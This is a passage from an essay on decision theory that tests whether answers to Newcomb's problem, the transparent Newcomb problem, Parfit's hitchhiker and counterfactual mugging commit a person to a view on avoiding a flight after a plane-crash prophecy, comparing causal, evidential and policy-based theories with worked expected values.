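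You can avoid much of this dispute if you act before hearing the prophecy. Suppose you expect to meet the prophet next week, and you instruct your airline to cancel your ticket and refuse to carry you if you report being told that you will die in a plane crash. All three approaches recommend this, as long as the prophecy is of the sort that depends on your policy. CDT recommends it because the instruction would keep you off a flight that was going to kill you, and EDT because people who leave such instructions seldom die in crashes. On the invented figures, the arrangement would be worth 0.0099.

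Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, discusses a purely mental version of this, which Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne call *binding*. You turn your future self into an automaton that will carry out the plan. They conclude that an ideally rational agent needs this ability, and Schwarz has some sympathy with them. But he insists that a person who has bound themselves to take one box doesn't later *decide* to take one box, because by then there is nothing left to decide. A rational agent who has bound themselves could therefore stay at home after the prophecy without choosing irrationally. This would produce the behaviour wedrifid favours, but it doesn't support the claim that staying would be the right decision for someone still free to choose.

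Your commitment not to fly has to be reliable, so a mere resolution is probably not enough. If you would board anyway half the time, you get only about half of the benefit, because the prophet can truthfully warn you on the days when you would board.

A larger difficulty is that hardly anyone expects to meet a prophet. Wolfgang Spohn thinks we should commit in advance to one-boxing, even if we have no reason to expect Newcomb's problem. Schwarz replies with Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards two-boxers instead. A commenter answers that people often decide whether to trust us by judging our character, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. That is a fair point about trust, but it doesn't apply to prophecies, because nobody has a record of how often true ones depend on the listener's policy. The argument for committing in advance not to fly after a prophecy is that the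 commitment has almost no downside unless a prophecy comes.

A plan that looks best in advance can still be a bad one to follow. Schwarz describes a case in *Posts on: Decision Theory*. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever of the two she thinks you would take. Suppose you have no idea which that is. If you judge complete plans causally, "right door, black box" and "right door, white box" are worth $5 each, so the left door looks best. But if you go through the right door and then choose a box, you can expect to find $10. A supporter of FDT would say the mistake was to judge the plans causally, because the psychologist's prediction depends on the plan. A causal decision theorist who commits to the plan that looks best could still lose $3.

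If you have already heard the prophecy, it is too late to commit yourself in advance. Cancelling your ticket now is just another way of staying at home, so you still need a reason to stay.

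## Comparing the answer with answers to similar problems

You may be unsure whether to take the flight but have a firm opinion about another problem with the same structure, and that opinion might give you a reason to fly or not. This was the idea behind wedrifid's chart. A chart like that would also help you notice when your answers are inconsistent.

### The consistency test

To apply the test, you write down what you would do in several problems and work out what structure the problems share. You then check whether any single decision algorithm would give all of your answers.

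Suppose someone carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent and leaves it behind when the chance is 60 per cent. No rule that weighs the nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the risk of getting soaked would give both answers. Either this person has made a mistake or the two days differ in some other way, perhaps because they were travelling by car on the second day.

Any set of answers fits some algorithm, because a rule can simply list them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that always picks the alphabetically first option. You therefore have to limit the test to algorithms that somebody could have a reason to follow, and you may overlook some of them. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational person can't consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in a case that works like the salty soup, where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking.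 Causal decision theory recommends smoking and taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory recommends not smoking and taking one box. But functional decision theory recommends smoking and taking one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on how you decide and the lesion doesn't.

Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969, was also wary of this method. Yudkowsky quotes him challenging one-boxers to say how the problem differs from cases like the gum-chewing gene, in which he thought the right answer was clearer. Nozick added that you shouldn't try to settle an unclear case by producing a similar clear one and demanding to know the difference. If nobody can find a difference, you still have to explain why only one of the cases is clear.

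### The transparent Newcomb problem

The transparent Newcomb problem is the puzzle wedrifid thought closest to the prophecy. You can see inside two boxes. The small one contains $1,000, and the large one contains $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on Omega's forecast. In wedrifid's version, Omega is right 99 per cent of the time.

As in the ordinary problem, you average $990,000 if you take only the large box whatever you see, and $11,000 if you take both whatever you see.

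Now suppose you look in the large box and it is empty. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000, and taking only the large one gets you nothing. If the large box is full, taking both also gets you an extra $1,000. Either way, as Schwarz points out, you do better by taking both.

wedrifid would take the empty box anyway, on the grounds that a person who does so will rarely see an empty one. Another user was happy to let wedrifid have it and take the box with the money.

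Whether wedrifid's policy is the best one depends on what Omega predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares use what we can call the *full-box rule*, under which Omega fills the large box if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. Under an *empty-box rule*, Omega would fill it if it predicted that you would take only that box on seeing it empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes two more policies. A "conformist" takes only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, while a "rebel" does the reverse.

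| Policy | Average under the full-box rule | Average under the empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always take only the large box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Conformist | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Rebel | $10,010 | $990,990 |

Under the full-box rule, taking an empty box is a mistake even as a policy, because it costs $10 on average and has no effect on how often Omega fills the box. wedrifid's reason for taking the empty box works only under the empty-box rule. If you think the two rules are equally likely, the best policy is to always take only the large box, because the conformist and the rebel each average about half as much.

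Omega might instead try to forecast whether you will take one box or two. Either forecast would come true for a conformist, but neither would for a rebel, just as no announcement about today's flight is true of a contrarian who hears it.

### The empty box and the prophecy

The parts of the two problems line up as follows.

| Transparent boxes | Plane-crash prophecy |
|---|---|
| The large box is empty | You hear that you will die in a plane crash |
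| Taking only the empty box | Taking precautions that you know are useless |
| Taking both boxes | Flying |
| The $1,000 | The trip |
| People who would take an empty box rarely see one | People who would stay at home rarely hear the prophecy |

The plane case matches the empty-box rule because both depend on how you would respond to bad news. Someone who flies unless warned is a rebel in this sense, since they take the extra benefit when the news is good and give it up when the news is bad. The ratios of gain to loss are also similar. Under the empty-box rule, the gain from a rebel's willingness to take an empty box is about 98,000 times the loss. For avoiding planes after an infallible prophecy, the ratio is about 99,000, judged in advance.

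The match isn't perfect, however. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. Blindfolded, she would be in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she would take one box and average $990,000 instead of $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. But earplugs against the infallible prophet would be worth nothing to her, because she would fly whether or not she heard a warning, and her chance of dying would be 1 in 100,000 either way.

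### Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging

In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you are lying. Being left in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. You have now reached the city and must decide whether to pay.

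CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, since you are already safe. Policy choice recommends paying, because people who would pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. People who wouldn't pay lose $990,000 on average, because the driver usually leaves them behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this equivalent to seeing a full box in the transparent problem, since in both cases someone has given you a large benefit because they predicted that you would then give up $1,000. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the stories influence these philosophers, because one draws attention to dying and the other to money. They also note that refusing to pay means betraying a person who saved your life, and they have little trust in intuitions that vary with such framing.

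But the betrayal may be a real difference between the two problems, not just a difference in framing. If keeping your word to your rescuer is worth more than $1,000 to you, CDT recommends paying her in Parfit's hitchhiker. It still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because you have promised Omega nothing. So you can call someone who pays and takes both boxes inconsistent only after checking that they don't care about the promise.

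Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a stranger case. Omega, who never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Policy choice therefore recommends paying. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because the coin has already landed and paying will bring no benefit. Nesov finds both answers appealing, and ends by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning.

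The infallible prophecy is more like the mugging than the hitchhiker. The hitchhiker has already received what they are paying for, but the person who pays Omega never will, and neither will an avoider who stays home after an infallible warning and dies there. In the latter two cases, the policy helps only in histories that didn't happen. The loss is much rarer for the avoider, who gives up about one trip in 10 million, whereas the payer loses $100 half of the time.

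One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* replaced Omega with a neighbour called Bob. Two lottery tickets are left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Another reader thought you should repay him. But you still live near Bob, which affects what you gain by paying. It was also unclear whether Bob would have handed over a winning ticket only if you would have paid him for a losing one. Without that condition, the problem doesn't have the structure of the mugging.

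### What each theory recommends

The next table assumes that you care only about money, the trip and staying alive.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, large one full | Both | Both | One, under the full-box rule |
| Transparent boxes, large one empty | Both | Both | One, under the empty-box rule |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
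| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Plane, infallible prophet | Stay if you are more than about 50% likely to fly | Fly | Stay |
| Plane, false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 | Stay if you are more than about 2% likely to fly | Stay | Stay |
| Plane, pilot who will kill you wherever you are | Fly | Fly | Fly |

The two rows about prophets rest on the assumption that the prophecy depends on your policy. In the row about the murderous pilot it doesn't, so all three theories recommend taking the trip.

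The answers under policy choice also depend on when you judge the policy. *Can you control the past?* says it is extremely unclear which state of knowledge you should judge policies from. In the mugging, you should pay if you judge from before the toss and refuse if you judge from after it. Two people who both choose policies could therefore give different answers without either being inconsistent.

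### Testing wedrifid's claim

wedrifid claimed that someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem but both transparent boxes should, to be consistent, not bother to avoid flying.

wedrifid suspected that such a person had slipped somewhere. Perhaps seeing the money made them think about it differently. Or perhaps they wanted to take both boxes only when they were unlucky, without noticing that this policy might be the cause of their bad luck. But the table shows that EDT gives this pair of answers on principle. While the large box is shut, your choice is evidence about what it contains. Once you can see inside, it isn't.

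Of the three theories, only EDT gives that pair, and EDT also recommends flying after an infallible prophecy. So wedrifid is right if the person follows EDT and the prophet can't be wrong. Wedrifid seems to have had this case in mind, having assumed a prediction that already allowed for everything you would do. Even in this case, EDT recommends flying only if the trip is worth something to a passenger who dies. Otherwise, EDT ranks flying and not flying equally.

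The claim fails if the prophet is slightly fallible. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, EDT recommends staying at home. Seeing the empty box corresponds to hearing from a prophet who can't be wrong, even though Omega is fallible, because Omega's 1 per cent error rate applies to its predictions of your choice, and you can see that the box is empty.

A fallible prophet is more like a large box made of frosted glass. Suppose the box looks empty to you, and empty boxes look empty 99 times as often as full ones do. If you take only the large box, the odds that it is full were 99 to 1 before you looked and are now even, so your expected sum is $500,000. If you take both boxes, the chance that the large one is full is only about 1 in 10,000, and your expected sum is about $1,100. Under EDT, you should therefore take only the large box, unless the glass is so clear that empty boxes look empty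 more than about 99,000 times as often as full ones, in which case you should take both.

A follower of EDT can therefore, without inconsistency, take one box in Newcomb's problem when the contents of the large box are hidden, take both boxes when its contents are visible, and refuse to fly after a fallible prophet's warning.

You also can't be sure that someone who gives wedrifid's pair of answers follows EDT. A causal decision theorist would give them too if they had bound themselves in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as Schwarz thinks a rational person might, but came across the transparent boxes without notice. After an infallible prophecy they might well stay at home, because CDT recommends this to anyone who thinks they will probably fly.

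wedrifid's claim says nothing about people who take both boxes in both problems. You might expect the chart to place them easily, since CDT explains both answers. But versions of CDT that agree about the boxes can disagree about the prophecy.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, revisits his 1980s correspondence with Lewis about this. Lewis thought the versions of CDT differed mainly in emphasis. Rabinowicz replied that they diverge when an agent believes they have foreknowledge of a chance event. In Howard Sobel's version, the agent weighs outcomes by what they take the outcomes' objective chances to be, while in Lewis's they use their credences about what will happen given the act and given how things depend on it.

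Suppose that whether your flight crashes is purely a matter of chance. Sobel's formula then recommends flying however reliable the prophet is, as do the versions of CDT that Gallow criticised. Lewis's formula gives the same advice as EDT. Rabinowicz prefers "centered" chances, which take account of what happens after the choice. If you are going to board and the plane is going to crash, the centered chance of a crash given that you board is 1. With centered chances, the advice depends on how likely you think you are to fly, as it does in the CDT column of the table.

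Schwarz's *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* describes the same split with a coin. A time traveller offers you a game in which you toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. He adds that every fair coin tossed today lands tails. Lewis's version and EDT both recommend refusing. Under Gibbard and Harper's version, you should do whatever you think you won't do. As with Gallow's coins, the news is only about tosses that actually happen, so a toss you aren't going to make would still have been worth 50 cents on average. Schwarz doesn't say which answer is right. If you know only that somebody takes both boxes, you can't tell which of these versions they follow, so you can't tell whether they will board the plane.

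### Differences that justify different answers

Different answers to two problems can be consistent if the message depends on your policy in only one of them. A person who would take an empty box under the empty-box rule can still fly, without being inconsistent, when a murderous pilot will find them wherever they go.

The direction of the dependence matters too. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet one of the two, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third.

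In Newcomb's problem, it also matters whether the source reports your choice or predicts it. Suppose a time traveller watches you choose, then goes back and fills the large box accordingly. Your choice now causes the contents, so CDT agrees with EDT that you should take one box, as Price and Liu observe. A causal decision theorist could therefore take both boxes from Omega and one from the traveller. It doesn't follow that they should avoid planes after a traveller's prophecy, because the crash causes the prophecy, and they want to avoid the crash, not the prophecy.

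A predictor may also work by simulating you, and *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that you might then be the simulation. Suppose you see a full box and Omega follows the full-box rule. If you are simulated, taking one box causes Omega to fill the box for the real you. Even CDT therefore recommends taking one box if you care about what the real you gets and think the chance that you are simulated is above about 1 in 1,000. This argument gives you no reason to avoid flying after a time traveller's prophecy, because the traveller has only read a report and has not simulated you.

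Reports have their own weakness, since someone can fake the evidence behind them. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) discusses an example by the philosopher Nikk Effingham, in which his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Suppose you tortured or hypnotised the present Effingham into believing in a war that never happened, poisoned him with polonium and sent him back in time. The story would be consistent, and everyone else would live. Effingham thinks it would be rational to do this. Leaving a fake crash report for the traveller to find uses the same trick but does much less harm, so you could approve of that and still refuse to torture anyone.

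What you give up by taking a precaution also matters in less exotic cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, staying at home reduces your risk by an amount worth about 90. If the trip is a holiday worth 1, EDT recommends staying. If it is your only chance to see a dying parent and is worth 100, EDT and CDT both recommend going. It is therefore consistent to cancel the holiday but fly to see the parent.

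### Consistent answers that are wrong

The test can still show that some people's answers are inconsistent. Suppose someone doesn't care about keeping promises and pays Parfit's driver only because paying is the best policy. But they take both transparent boxes when the large one is full, even though they know that Omega follows the full-box rule. The two problems have the same structure and nearly the same sums, and none of the three theories gives both answers. This person should change one of their answers, but the test doesn't show which. Yudkowsky and Soares would have them leave the $1,000 in the small box, while Schwarz would have them take it.

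Someone may answer similar problems consistently and still be wrong about all of them. For example, always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet is consistent, but nobody should follow that rule.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne go further and argue that Newcomb problems can't show which decision theory is correct, even when they involve time travel. They think that each side's reasons carry no weight by the other's standards, and that both sides can look absurd without being irrational. Whether or not they are right, a matching set of answers to similar problems can't settle what to do after an infallible prophecy, because both sides can produce one. A follower of EDT will board the plane and a person who chooses policies will stay at home, each in line with their other answers.
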